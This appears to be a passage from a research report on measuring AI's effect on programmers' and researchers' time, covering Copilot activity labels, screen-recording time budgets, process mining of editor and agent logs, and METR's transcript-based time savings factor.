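The first four rows, all activities related to Copilot, add up to just over half the session. That time can't all be counted as lost, because reading a suggestion can replace writing the same code by hand.

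The share of time spent verifying also varied widely between programmers, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. According to the supplement by Mozannar and colleagues, verifying took 30% of the time when people wrote simple, repetitive classes, but it wasn't among the top three activities during data analysis. Only two people did each of these tasks, so the figures are rough. Still, data analysis is closer to what AI researchers do, so a time budget from ordinary software engineering may not apply to them.

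The labels also show how much checking happens after acceptance. When programmers planned to check a suggestion later, they accepted it an average of 3.25 seconds after it appeared. With the later checking included, the average time was 15.21 seconds. They later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had verified before accepting.

Each programmer labelled only their own session, so two people might have used the same label for different things, and nobody could measure how often they agreed. If somebody checked a suggestion and then wrote new code before the next event, the whole interval counted as writing under the labelling rules, so the table understates verifying time. Participants answered "I don't know" for intervals covering 6.5% of session time, mostly because the video was unclear, and the researchers excluded those intervals.

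### Recovering the states from logs alone

If software could predict these labels from a log, analysts could label a few sessions by hand and use it to label thousands more. The software would have to infer what the programmer was doing between logged events. *When to Show a Suggestion* (2023), a follow-up on improving the timing of Copilot's suggestions, treats this activity as a hidden variable.

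Mozannar and colleagues tested how well a model could predict a programmer's state from the programmer's previous actions, the length of the file, and features of the prompt and suggestion. They trained it on 20 programmers, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 21. The model was right 30.8% of the time, compared with 24.9% for always guessing the most common state, so the log helped only slightly.

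The model did better when it only had to tell verifying apart from everything else, with an AUC of 0.69. Given a random interval of verifying and a random interval of something else, it would rate the first as more likely to be verifying 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That might be good enough to decide when to show a suggestion, but it would leave large errors in an estimate of how many minutes one person spent verifying.

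These results may understate how well activities can be inferred from logs. The researchers had little training data, and they used only information available by the time a suggestion appeared, because they hoped to adapt Copilot while people worked. An analyst labelling old logs can also use what happened after the suggestion. For example, if a programmer paused for a minute and then corrected the suggestion, they had probably been checking it.

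### Programmers who use screen readers

Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era*, report times in minutes for a newer version of Copilot, whose agent could edit files and run commands. They recorded 16 programmers who use screen readers, software that reads the contents of the screen aloud. Thirteen were blind and three had low vision. The researchers labelled the recordings themselves, first agreeing on standards using one session from each of four tasks, then discussing differences as they arose.

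Participants spent an average of 61.14 minutes on a task. Reviewing the assistant's responses took the most time, at 11.73 minutes, followed by prompting, at 7.51 minutes. Prompting included 5.92 minutes of writing and refining prompts and 1.59 minutes of preparation, such as choosing a model and attaching files.

Reviewing took 11.73 minutes, and its share of the time depends on what the total includes. It was 19% of the whole 61 minutes and 27% of the 43.88 minutes spent on programming-related activities, which exclude matters such as network problems. If the total also excludes the time the assistant was working, 38.29 minutes remain and the share rises to 31%.

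These minutes probably don't apply to sighted programmers. A screen reader presents code one piece at a time, so its users can't skim a page for the part that changed. Most participants had little or no experience with Copilot, and they thought aloud as they worked, which may have slowed them down. The researchers had also adjusted the tasks so that AI couldn't solve them in one attempt, which made participants more likely to prompt and review repeatedly. Only one of the 16 participants met every requirement of their task, so most of the totals are time spent on unfinished tasks.

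One result does match the Copilot study, in that participants also checked code after accepting it. When they reviewed code in the editor, they spent 2.61 minutes on it before accepting changes and 2.47 minutes afterwards. The two studies differ in their tools and participants, so checking after acceptance is probably common more generally.

| | Becker and colleagues | Mozannar and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
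|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Developers' own projects | Short set tasks | Longer set tasks |
| Average recording | 68 minutes | 12 minutes | 61 minutes |
| Who labelled it | Paid labellers | The programmers | The researchers |
| Reviewing AI output | 9%, including cleaning up | 22% | 19% |
| Time AI was working | 4%, counted as waiting | 4%, counted as waiting | 9% |

The difference between 9% and 22% doesn't show that developers checked less in METR's trial. Copilot displayed suggestions whenever people paused, so its users had something to verify every few seconds. They also labelled their own activity and could count a moment's thought as verifying, whereas METR's labellers could count only what the screen showed. Anyone tracking verification over several years would have to keep the labelling method fixed.

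### Having AI label the screen

Chan and colleagues propose software that would use AI to sort researchers' screen activity into labelled categories. They call it an "AI-powered Toggl", after a popular time tracker. Eight of the suggested categories cover ordinary research: writing and debugging code, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, reading papers, designing systems, meetings, and setting up infrastructure. Three more cover prompting AI, reviewing its output and debugging its behaviour. A company would report the mean and median share of time spent on each category and track how they change.

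Chan and colleagues consider the idea moderately feasible and expect it to get easier as AI improves. They haven't built or tested the software. Some of the categories would be hard to identify even for a person watching the screen, because they describe why a researcher is doing something. A researcher with a Python file open may be designing an experiment, debugging one, or reviewing an agent's work. A good labelling system would probably need the agent's transcript and the preceding hour of activity as well as the current image.

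To test such a system, researchers could label a sample of their own recordings and compare the results with the AI's. They would need error rates for each category, because a system that is usually right can still give a misleading trend. Suppose a researcher reads code for 60 minutes a day, and 10 of those minutes are spent checking AI output. The software recognises 80% of the checking but also mistakes 10% of the other reading for checking. It reports:

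0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 13 minutes

A year later, the researcher spends 30 of the 60 minutes checking AI output, and the software reports 0.8 × 30 + 0.1 × 30 = 27 minutes. Checking time has tripled, but the reported figure has only about doubled. An analyst who knows the error rates can correct the reported figures by subtracting 6 and dividing by 0.7, which gives the true times of 10 and 30 minutes. This correction works only while the error rates stay the same, and a redesigned editor could change them suddenly.

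Even with perfect labels, the share of time spent on each activity would not measure acceleration. Suppose AI halves the time it takes to code an experiment, and a researcher then codes twice as many. The share of the week spent coding stays the same while the number of experiments doubles. Chan and colleagues intend the measure mainly to show how far AI has taken over research tasks and how much time people spend on oversight, and they warn that time is an imperfect guide to productivity. They also note that shares can change because a company's priorities have changed, and that shares are hard to compare between researchers who have different skills or work on different problems.

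Screen recordings don't capture thinking, which is a more serious omission in research than in routine programming. Chan and colleagues point out that software can't record how hard someone is concentrating or how long they think about a problem outside the office. If AI does more of the coding and researchers spend the extra time deciding what to try next, the recordings would miss a growing part of their work.

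### Being watched

Recording people can change how they work. One developer in METR's trial, who recorded about 31 hours, later wrote that he didn't tab away or get distracted easily because someone was always watching. Becker and colleagues report that developers broadly didn't feel the study had significantly affected how they normally worked, but people may not notice such an effect in themselves.

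Recording can bias the measured speed uplift if it shortens tasks by a different proportion with AI than without it. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes of focused work either way. When developers aren't being recorded, distractions add 10 minutes without AI and 25 minutes with it, because waiting for the agent gives people more opportunities to get distracted. The uplift is then 110/125, or 0.88x, a slowdown. If recording eliminated all the distractions, the measured uplift would be 1x. The bias would run the other way if people got more distracted during unaided work, perhaps because they found it duller. In METR's trial, the share of idle time was higher with AI even though developers knew they were being recorded, so recording didn't remove the difference entirely.

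An observer effect may fade over months of recording, but longer recording raises greater privacy concerns. Recordings can capture private messages, passwords and colleagues who never agreed to take part. METR told its developers that it wouldn't share the videos outside the organisation, though it might watch them for quality control or analyse them with private language models. The developers were also volunteers, and METR paid them $150 an hour. Employees may find it harder to refuse when their manager proposes recording, and may worry that the company will use idle minutes to judge their performance.

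At an AI company, screen recordings may also capture unreleased models and research plans. Chan and colleagues rate time allocation data as low to moderate in sensitivity overall, but warn that detailed breakdowns could reveal a company's priorities or weaknesses. They suggest companies could share some measures only with auditors or selected government officials.

As a compromise, software could label each image on the researcher's own computer, delete it, and keep only the daily totals. This protects privacy much better than storing video, but nobody could check the labels or apply new categories to old work. A company could keep full recordings from a few volunteers for a limited time and use them to estimate the software's error rates. But the volunteers might differ from their colleagues, particularly if the people who decline spend the most time waiting for agents or working on something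 else.

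## Process mining of developer work

A time budget shows how many minutes a developer spent checking AI output, but not whether the checking led to acceptance or to another round of repairs. Process mining keeps that information because it uses an event log to reconstruct how work flows. Companies mostly use it to study routine processes such as handling orders and invoices. Researchers developed the first algorithms in the late 1990s, and by 2023 more than 40 vendors sold process mining software (Berti, Koren and colleagues, 2023, *OCEL (Object-Centric Event Log) 2.0 Specification*).

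Each event in the log needs a timestamp, an activity (the name of the step) and a case (the run of the process that the event belongs to, such as one order or one session with an AI system). Discovery uses these to map the process, conformance checking compares the log with an expected process, and performance analysis finds where the time went. According to van der Aalst's *Process Mining*, the aim is to uncover an organisation's actual processes, which may differ from the ones its staff would describe.

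### Two sessions with an AI system

Suppose a log contains two sessions in which a developer asks an AI system for a change:

| Case | Activity | Start | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Prompt | 9:00 | 3 |
| A | Wait | 9:03 | 6 |
| A | Verify | 9:09 | 5 |
| A | Accept | 9:14 | 0 |
| B | Prompt | 10:00 | 2 |
| B | Wait | 10:02 | 4 |
| B | Verify | 10:06 | 6 |
| B | Fix | 10:12 | 9 |
| B | Verify | 10:21 | 3 |
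| B | Accept | 10:24 | 0 |

The simplest method of discovery is to build a directly-follows graph. Each activity becomes a node, and an arrow joins two activities if the second ever came immediately after the first in the same case. The number on the arrow is how often that happened:

| Arrow | Count |
|---|---|
| Prompt → Wait | 2 |
| Wait → Verify | 2 |
| Verify → Accept | 2 |
| Verify → Fix | 1 |
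| Fix → Verify | 1 |

The last two arrows form a loop. The inductive miner algorithm turns such a graph into a tidier model by repeatedly splitting it into parts that happen in sequence, in parallel, as alternatives or in a loop. Here the model would be prompting, then waiting, then verifying, with optional rounds of fixing and verifying again, and then accepting. It allows two or three rounds of fixing even though neither session had more than one, so a discovered process is partly a generalisation from the log.

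Performance analysis measures how long each activity took. The developer spent 5 minutes prompting, 10 waiting, 14 verifying and 9 fixing, for a total of 38. The loop of fixing and rechecking took 12 minutes, or about 32% of the total. Counting only the time spent fixing would give a repair time of 9 minutes, because the 3 minutes of rechecking are included in verifying. The loop occurred only in session B, where it took up half the session, so an analyst would need many more sessions before treating 32% as typical.

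For conformance checking, suppose a team expects developers to verify every AI change before accepting it, and again after any fix. Sessions A and B conform, but a third session, with 2 minutes of prompting, 5 minutes of waiting and then acceptance, does not. Analysts commonly score a deviation by counting the fewest steps they would have to add or remove to make the session fit. Here the score is one, for the missing verification. The third session is also the fastest, so an analyst could use the check to detect that some of a measured speedup comes from skipped verification. The expected process has to be realistic, though, because Copilot users often checked code after accepting it, and a rule requiring verification before acceptance would flag them as careless.

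### Editors and repositories

Process mining has been applied to code editors only for a short time and on a small scale. In one study, researchers adapted Rabbit Eclipse, a logging plugin for the Eclipse editor, and recorded six programmers as they spent up to an hour writing a set of related Java classes. About half started with the general class and moved on to the specific ones, while the others worked in the opposite order. The process graph for the hardest class had more loops than the graph for the easiest. The plugin did not group events into cases, the individual runs of a process, so the researchers treated each programmer as a case. *Profiling Software Developers with Process Mining and N-Gram Language Models* (2021) applied similar methods to a Python programming contest. Neither experiment involved AI assistance.

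Repositories provide much larger logs. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) studied 29,585 pull requests made with five AI coding tools, mostly in mid-2025. They defined the phases in advance instead of discovering them from the logs, then calculated how often pull requests moved between phases and how long they stayed in each. With GitHub Copilot's agent, 90.3% of pull requests went into review, where they spent a median of 3 hours. With OpenAI's tools, 76.5% finished without a recorded review.

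Those 3 hours are elapsed time, including any time the code waited for a reviewer, so they can't go into a sum of attended minutes. Chung and Hassan point out that a 30-second approval and a thorough review look identical in their log. The log also doesn't show who decided to merge a change. Automated accounts merged 54 of the pull requests, but a person had already reviewed 33 of those.

How Chung and Hassan extracted the log also affected which work the study covered. They dropped 42% of the Copilot pull requests because their histories had no recorded ending. Most of these histories had reached the download limit of 30 events. The study therefore probably missed many of the pull requests with the most rounds of review and revision, which matter most for measuring loops.

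### Turning events into activities

The sessions above came with activities already labelled, but real logs contain file openings, shell commands and keystrokes. An editor log can hold thousands of events across hundreds of types, and a graph with an arrow for every observed pair would be unreadable. Analysts therefore group low-level events into activities before mining the log. Much of the recent work on this step uses coding-agent logs, which record every command.

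*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) converted 4,000 agent runs into graphs. Two agents each ran with four language models on the same 500 software issues. Rules assigned actions to three phases: finding the fault, patching it and validating the patch. The same command can belong to different phases, so the rules also depend on the agent's earlier actions. Running the tests counts as finding the fault if the agent hasn't yet changed the program, and as validation if it has.

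A similar rule could help with human work. Software could count a test run as verifying if it followed an AI edit, which METR's labellers didn't do. The rule would still mislabel runs in which the developer was testing something else.

Liu and colleagues then shortened each run to a string of phases. One agent's attempt at a bug became L5 P5 L P V, meaning five steps locating the fault, five patching, one more of each, and one validating. The same agent with a different model produced L6 P and fixed the bug without validating the fix. The researchers compared these strings with the plan in the agent's instructions, a form of conformance checking. They also counted how often each agent repeated an earlier action, and found more repetition in failed runs.

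Tool names alone are a poor guide to activities. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 made 37% of its recognised edits with the built-in editing tool in one software environment and 92% in another. An analyst who counted only calls to that tool could mistake a change of environment for a large increase in editing. To avoid this, Badertdinov and Golubev wrote rules that map commands from different environments to a shared set of activities, and applied them to 143,209 runs.

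A check of the rules on 500 actions compared their labels with those of six language models. Where at least five of the models agreed on the main activity, the rules matched them 82.4% of the time. For the type of edit, such as creating or deleting a file, the rules matched 68.8% of the time. No person labelled the actions, so the comparison would miss mistakes that the rules and the models share.

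Labelling errors distort counts of loops more than activity totals. In a total, a verifying step labelled as fixing may cancel out a fixing step labelled as verifying. But a loop of verifying, fixing and verifying again is identified correctly only if all three labels are right. If each label were right 82.4% of the time and the errors were independent, this would happen 0.824³ = 56% of the time. Errors can also make loops appear in the data that never happened.

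Mining agents' runs revealed differences that success rates did not show. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents that used different models in the same environment and solved nearly the same share of tasks. Every pair differed reliably on at least two of six workflow measures, such as the number of actions and how often the agent ran tests. Random halves of a single agent's runs differed this much only 6.4% of the time. Other studies, including *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025), look for four-step sequences that are more common in failures than in successes.

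In these benchmark runs, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected its changes after the final edit in 12.7% of runs at its lowest effort setting and 66.8% at its highest. The runs contain no human time, so the logs can't show whether the extra steps would reduce the time a person spends verifying or only lengthen the wait.

An analyst also needs enough runs to see the rarer paths. Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, ran a toy calculator, built from several AI agents, 290 times on the same sum. They treated each run as a case and each combination of agent and tool as an activity. The graph revealed that the manager agent usually did the arithmetic itself instead of delegating it. To have a 95% chance of seeing a path that occurs in a share p of runs, the number of runs n must satisfy:

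(1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05

It takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a path that occurs in 1% of runs. With only six programmers, as in the Eclipse experiment, about 40% of programmers would have to share a way of working for it to have the same chance of appearing.

### Sessions between people and AI systems

*Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how people work with AI. It uses 11,579 chat sessions that 899 developers using Cursor and GitHub Copilot had saved in public repositories. A language model labelled the purpose of each of the developers' 74,998 messages, choosing from 20 categories such as asking for a change or describing a fault. Two researchers agreed on labels for a sample of 400 messages, and the model's labels scored 0.80 against theirs on F1, a measure that combines missed and false labels. Before the researchers discussed their differences,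 their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.67, so some of the categories were hard for people too.

To find loops, Tang and colleagues calculated the lift of each transition, which compares how often one activity follows another with how often it occurs in general:

lift = P(next is j, given that the current activity is i) / P(next is j)

In sessions A and B, one in three verifications was followed by a fix, compared with one in eight of all transitions. The lift from verifying to fixing is therefore (1/3) / (1/8), or about 2.7. In the real chats, the lift from describing a fault to reporting that a repair had failed was 2.87, and the lift in the other direction was 1.70. Developers and AI systems evidently get into repair loops, but the study counted messages and didn't measure how long the loops took.

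The data has other limitations. About two thirds of the repositories had a single contributor, and many were small personal projects. The saved chats didn't consistently show when developers accepted or rejected code. Tang and colleagues also excluded 1,705 sessions with command-line agents such as Claude Code, partly because their logs mixed the developer's messages with tool output.

An analyst needs to link chats to edits before mining the whole process. *RECAP* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a plugin that merges both into one timeline. The team used it to collect 2,034 prompts and 8,239 edits from 41 students on a university course. Even a linked log may leave out the developer's judgement of the AI's responses. *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026) compares three existing formats for recording AI use or programming and finds that none has a place for the user's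 assessment of a response. An analyst using these formats has to infer whether the user checked a response from what the user did next.

### When one prompt serves several tasks

So far, this section has treated each session as one case, but a session isn't always one task. Tang and colleagues found that developers often opened a new chat to clear out old context and then carried on with the same work. If each chat is a case, the analyst will split such a task and may miss a loop that runs across the break. The longest sessions they studied often mixed several tasks.

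Choosing the task as the case creates a different difficulty. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to change the code that loads training data because two experiments, X and Y, both need the change. The researcher watches the agent work, then checks the result for each experiment:

| Event | Minutes | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 4 | X and Y |
| Wait | 6 | X and Y |
| Verify for X | 5 | X |
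| Verify for Y | 7 | Y |

Suppose a developer spends 22 minutes on two tasks, X and Y, which share a prompt and the wait for its response. Traditional process mining assigns each event to only one case, so the analyst has to copy the prompt and the wait into the cases for both tasks. The log then shows 15 minutes for X and 17 for Y, a total of 32. If the tasks would have taken 44 minutes without AI, the measured speed uplift falls from 2x to about 1.4x. Specialists call this duplication "convergence". *IBM Multilevel Process Mining vs de facto Object-Centric Process Mining approaches* (2025) describes a business equivalent, in which a payment that settles several invoices appears in the log once for each invoice.

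Treating the whole session as the case avoids the duplication but can produce false loops, a problem known as divergence. If the researcher verifies X, fixes Y and then verifies X again, the log reads verify, fix, verify, and the graph shows a repair loop for X that never happened. False loops are more likely when someone runs several agents at once.

Object-centric event logs let an event belong to any number of objects, such as tasks, files, commits and people. The format that Berti and colleagues define has one list of events, one of objects, and one of links of the form (event, role, object). Each event is stored only once, so the prompt above would have two links, one to X and one to Y, but its 4 minutes would count once in the total. Events in this format have a timestamp but no duration, so the logger must record when each activity starts and ends, or add its length as an extra field.

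In *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records*, Bala, Fournier and colleagues (2026) built such a log from eight years of activity in the open-source project Commitizen. It contains 21,488 events linked to 4,813 issues, commits and user accounts. They built it to design agents suited to the project, not to measure time, and called their work a proof of concept. They inferred each commit's purpose from its message, which worked only for the 62.2% of commits that followed the project's naming convention. Links between prompts and tasks would probably be harder to recover, since few people label their prompts.

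With an object-centric log, the analyst must also decide how to divide the time of a shared event among its tasks. Splitting the prompt and wait equally gives 10 minutes for X and 12 for Y, which add up to the correct total, but X alone might have needed nearly the whole prompt. The split doesn't affect the total time saved, but it does affect which kinds of task appear to benefit most from AI.

Another option is to put everything connected by shared objects into a single case. Adams and van der Aalst favour this approach in *Addressing Convergence, Divergence, and Deficiency Issues* because it avoids duplicated events, false loops, and deficiency, where events drop out because they belong to no case. It may suit orders better than research. If experiment X shares code with Y, and Y shares a dataset with Z, all three end up in one case, and a team's work for a whole month could end up in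 the same case.

### Queues, loops and the missing comparison

None of these studies mined the work of people doing AI research. Doing so would also require events from outside the editor, particularly from the software that schedules jobs on shared computers. Suppose a researcher submits an experiment at 11:00, it runs from 15:00 to 21:00, and the researcher opens the results at 9:00 the next morning. Of those 22 hours, the experiment waited 4 for compute and ran for 6, and the results sat unread for 12. An AI system that writes code faster would not shorten any of these periods, but an agent that reads the results overnight and starts the next experiment might remove most of the 12-hour delay. That gain would not show up in a total of the researcher's attended minutes.

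Process mining can therefore show where work waits and where steps repeat, but, like simple totals, it can't show how long the work would have taken without AI. A repair loop alone isn't evidence that AI slowed the work, because programmers also make and fix mistakes when they work without it. Without the loop, sessions A and B would have taken 26 minutes in total, but that is the time with better AI output rather than with no AI.

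Process mining could help explain the result of a randomised trial. For example, it could show whether AI reduced the time developers spent writing code but lengthened the rounds of testing and repair that followed.

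## Transcripts of coding agent sessions

Instead of running an experiment, an analyst can have a language model read a coding agent's transcript and estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI.

Amy Deng of METR tried this in *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents* (2026). Deng used 5,305 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which seven of METR's technical staff had produced in January 2026. For each person and day, Deng calculated a time savings factor:

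time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

The factor resembles speed uplift, but it covers only tasks people gave the agent, and both of its terms are estimates. It ranged from about 1.5x to 13x across the seven people. Deng calls these figures a soft upper bound on the true productivity gain, for reasons involving both terms and the choice of tasks.

### Counting time with AI

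Deng split each day into 10-minute windows and counted a window as working time if the person typed at least one message to Claude Code in it. If a person has six such windows (60 minutes) and the LLM judge estimates the work would have taken 4 hours unaided, the factor is 240/60, or 4x.

Like a short idle cutoff, this rule leaves out work the developer does without sending messages. If the developer spent another 40 minutes reading the agent's code and trying out the program, in windows without a message, the attended time is 100 minutes and the factor is 2.4x.

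Silent periods could easily be this long. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Claude Code writes an average of 2,400 words after each prompt. The average adult reads about 238 words a minute (cited in Long, Shi and colleagues' *ParallelPilot*, 2026), so reading all of that output would take about ten minutes. Most people probably skim, but a careful reader could spend a whole window reading without typing anything.

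The rule can also overcount, because a developer who types "yes, go on" and leaves the desk is still counted as working for 10 minutes. It therefore probably overstates working time for people who send many short replies and understates it for people who study a long result before answering.

The length of the window matters as well. Suppose a developer sends messages at 9:02, 9:04, 9:31 and 9:58, and the judge again puts the work at 4 hours:

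| Window length | Windows with a message | Time with AI | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3 | 15 minutes | 16x |
| 10 minutes | 3 | 30 minutes | 8x |
| 20 minutes | 3 | 60 minutes | 4x |

When messages are this sparse, the factor depends almost entirely on which window the analyst chooses. The choice matters less for someone who types every few minutes, because nearly every window, short or long, then contains a message.

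Analysts also have to know which messages a person typed. Some developers have Claude Code start further sessions, and the prompts it writes for those sessions can look just like a person's. Mistaking these prompts for human messages would add windows in which nobody was working. Deng checked 100 supposedly human messages from the staff member with the most advanced setup and found no obvious mistakes.

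### Estimating time without AI

The transcripts were too long for the judge, GPT-5, to read in full, so GPT-4o first summarised what the agent had done between human messages, leaving the code changes intact. GPT-5 then read the shortened transcript and estimated how long an experienced software engineer who already knew the project would need to produce the session's net successful output.

Much of what happens in an agent session would never happen without an agent, so Deng told the judge to leave it out:

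| In the transcript | What the judge should count |
|---|---|
| A task whose result the user rejects | Nothing |
| A request that the user drops in favour of another | Only the later request |
| Setting up or managing agents | Nothing |
| An explanation of code written in the same session | Nothing |
| A trivial bug that the agent introduces and then fixes | Nothing |
| A long design document | The time to arrive at the design, without the time to write it all down |

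Without these exclusions, an agent that made ten mistakes and corrected them would appear to have saved more time than one that got the code right the first time.

The judge still has to work out whether a task succeeded. It is instructed to treat a user who moves on to a new topic without complaint as satisfied, and to count nothing if the agent fails at a task and the user then exits. But users who give up on a session often don't say why, and Deng found that the judge tended to assume success in such cases. The judge also read each transcript separately, so it could credit the same work twice if a user abandoned one session and repeated the task in another.

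Two larger collections of transcripts suggest that measured success depends heavily on how success is defined. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathered almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. Only 59% of the code agents wrote ended up in a commit. Developers deleted most of the rest, and agents replaced some of it with better code, which a measure of net output should ignore. In half of all turns, users corrected the agent, reported a failure, rejected its work or interrupted it.

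In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, users with at least an intermediate grasp of the task achieved at least part of what they wanted in 91–92% of sessions. Only 28–33% of sessions were "verified" successes, meaning that Claude judged the session successful and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests or a commit. This stricter standard surely misses a lot of good work, since someone who only wanted an explanation has no tests to run. But counting only verified successes would reduce the number of successful sessions to about a third, and the time savings factor could fall by a similar proportion.

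### Checking the judge against people

To check the judge, Deng collected 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated how long the work in 26 of their own transcripts would have taken without AI, and one estimated this for eight more using only the resulting pull requests and issues. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, but some were further off.

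The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios, so guessing 2 hours for a one-hour task counts as the same error as guessing 20 hours for a ten-hour task. A high correlation means that the judge can tell long tasks from short ones, but its estimates could still be consistently too high or too low. A judge that always doubled the correct answer would have a perfect correlation of 1 and make every time savings factor twice as high as it should be.

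In most of the 34 cases, the judge's estimate was longer than the human one. This tendency matters more than the scatter because random errors partly cancel out when someone's day includes many sessions, but errors in the same direction do not.

Deng compares the 0.83 with results from an earlier test in Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated the length of 1,000 software tasks for which developers had tracked their time. Claude's estimates had a log correlation of 0.46 with the tracked times, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own advance estimates. The comparison makes METR's judge look better than it should, because the judge saw the finished code, while Claude saw only each task's title and description. Deng also had only people's guesses to compare the judge's estimates with, not tracked times.

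People can underestimate how long tasks take. For *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of AI on long financial tasks, a finance professional estimated that the tasks would take an average of 12.5 hours. The analysts who did them took more than 18, partly because they had to follow the benchmark's grading criteria instead of their usual methods. If METR's staff similarly underestimated how long their work would take by hand, the judge's longer estimates would be more accurate than they seem.

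Deng also asked several staff members how many times faster Claude Code had made the tasks they used it for that day. Every answer was lower than the speedup calculated from that person's transcripts, and most were below its 90% confidence interval. Developers in METR's earlier trial had overestimated how much AI helped them, so the judge's figures, which were higher than the staff's own estimates, may well be too high.

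In another check, the amount of code that one person committed each day explained about 46% of the variation in the judge's daily estimates. This is weak support because the judge was given the code changes, and their length could have influenced the estimates despite an instruction to consider how hard the changes were.

The judge therefore seems good enough to distinguish a factor of 2 from a factor of 20, but it can't distinguish 2 from 3.

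### Running several agents at once

Agent concurrency is the number of agents one person runs at the same time. Deng averaged it over the time when at least one agent was active. Someone who runs one agent for 40 minutes and two for the next 20 has an average concurrency of (40 × 1 + 20 × 2)/60, or 1.33.

Running agents in parallel can raise the factor, because Deng counts each window of the developer's time once but adds up the work of all the agents. Suppose a developer messages three agents within one 10-minute window, and each then does work that would take 40 minutes by hand. The developer spent only 10 minutes, so the factor is 120/10, or 12x, compared with 4x for one agent. Counting the window separately for each session would give 30 minutes and a factor of 4x, which would hide any benefit of running agents in parallel.

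The staff who ran more agents did tend to have higher factors:

| Staff member | Average main agents | Time savings factor | Hours a day using Claude Code | Days active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.62x | 11.32 | 26 |
| B | 1.52 | 6.34x | 4.05 | 19 |
| C | 1.40 | 5.08x | 3.87 | 18 |
| D | 1.17 | 3.90x | 1.98 | 11 |
| E | 1.19 | 3.33x | 2.99 | 20 |
| F | 1.26 | 3.15x | 3.19 | 20 |
| G | 1.05 | 2.11x | 1.26 | 11 |

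Concurrency alone can't explain these differences. Staff member A ran 2.2 times as many agents as G but had a factor 5.5 times as high. Before starting an agent, A wrote detailed plans and instructions for checking the work, so that some agents ran for one to three hours without help. He often had more than ten terminal sessions open and kept separate copies of a project so that several agents could change it at once. People who work this way may also choose larger tasks that are easy to separate, and Deng doesn't claim that concurrency caused the higher factors.

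A's figures are hard to take literally. If the same 11.32 hours were used in the denominator, the judge's estimates imply that he did about 130 hours of unaided work a day, or more than three ordinary working weeks. He wouldn't have done all of that work by hand.

His most extreme session had a factor of 196x. He sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification, which the judge estimated would take a person 785 minutes. The session was counted as taking about 4 minutes of his time. To get a figure for a single session, Deng divided each window equally among the sessions a person was using in it, and he was evidently using several. An equal split could be badly wrong for one session, although it doesn't change the daily total. The mean and median across his sessions were fairly close, so his high overall factor probably didn't come from a few cases like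 this.

### What people do while agents run

A developer running several agents may instruct one while waiting for another, whereas a developer watching a single agent loses that time. Long and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed fourteen experienced users, who said that downtime was a common reason for starting more agents. Eight of them typically ran three at once. One said that running five or six agents felt like full-time coding again, because it meant almost constantly answering their questions or redirecting them.

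When a developer constantly switches between agents and sends them messages, the window rule counts each window once, so the total is about right. But nobody can say how long any particular task took, because the developer's attention was divided among all of them. METR had the same problem in its second trial.

Many people do something between work and rest while they wait for an agent. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai et al., 2026) reports interviews with 12 people at a large technology company who used agents regularly. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, 11 switched to other work, and seven looked at their phones or social media. The groups overlap because people did different things on different occasions. Interviewees found it hard to predict whether a wait would last seconds or an hour. Some tried to plan their next step while they watched.

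In METR's calculation, all of these people would have the same time with AI if they typed their messages at the same moments. The window rule doesn't count 25 minutes spent watching the agent or looking at a phone. It also doesn't count the time a developer loses by still being distracted ten minutes after the agent finishes.

Supervising several agents also takes effort. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that shows what each agent is doing and which of them need attention, then had 16 developers work with and without it. With the dashboard, the developers completed short programming tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent on average at their busiest moment. They didn't report significantly more control over the agents or more success in redirecting them. The experiment didn't measure how much people gain from running three agents instead of one, but it suggests that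 keeping track of agents took a good deal of time without the dashboard.

### Work that people do only because of AI

The time savings factor tends to overstate the gain in value, as does any speedup calculated from the tasks people do now, because those tasks include work that people wouldn't have done without AI.

*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) gives the best-known estimate of how much AI-assisted work would not otherwise have been done. The 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers surveyed estimated that, on average, 27% of their work with Claude wouldn't have happened without it. Their examples included interactive dashboards, documentation, extra tests and exploratory work that would have taken too long by hand. Separately, an analysis of Claude Code transcripts at the company classified 8.6% of tasks as "papercut" fixes, which address small annoyances that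 people would normally leave alone.

The 27% is a rough figure because respondents chose between bands such as 0–20% and 20–40%, as Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* shows. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints of the bands, the true average of the percentages people had in mind could be from 17% to 37%. The question also covered only the share of work, not how long that work would have taken by hand. People presumably use AI for extra tasks that are slow to do manually, so those tasks could make up a larger share of the unaided time than of the work.

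METR's small sample gives some support for this. One staff member assessed eight pull requests and judged that, without AI, they would not have done 3.5 of them. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated time that all eight would have taken without AI.

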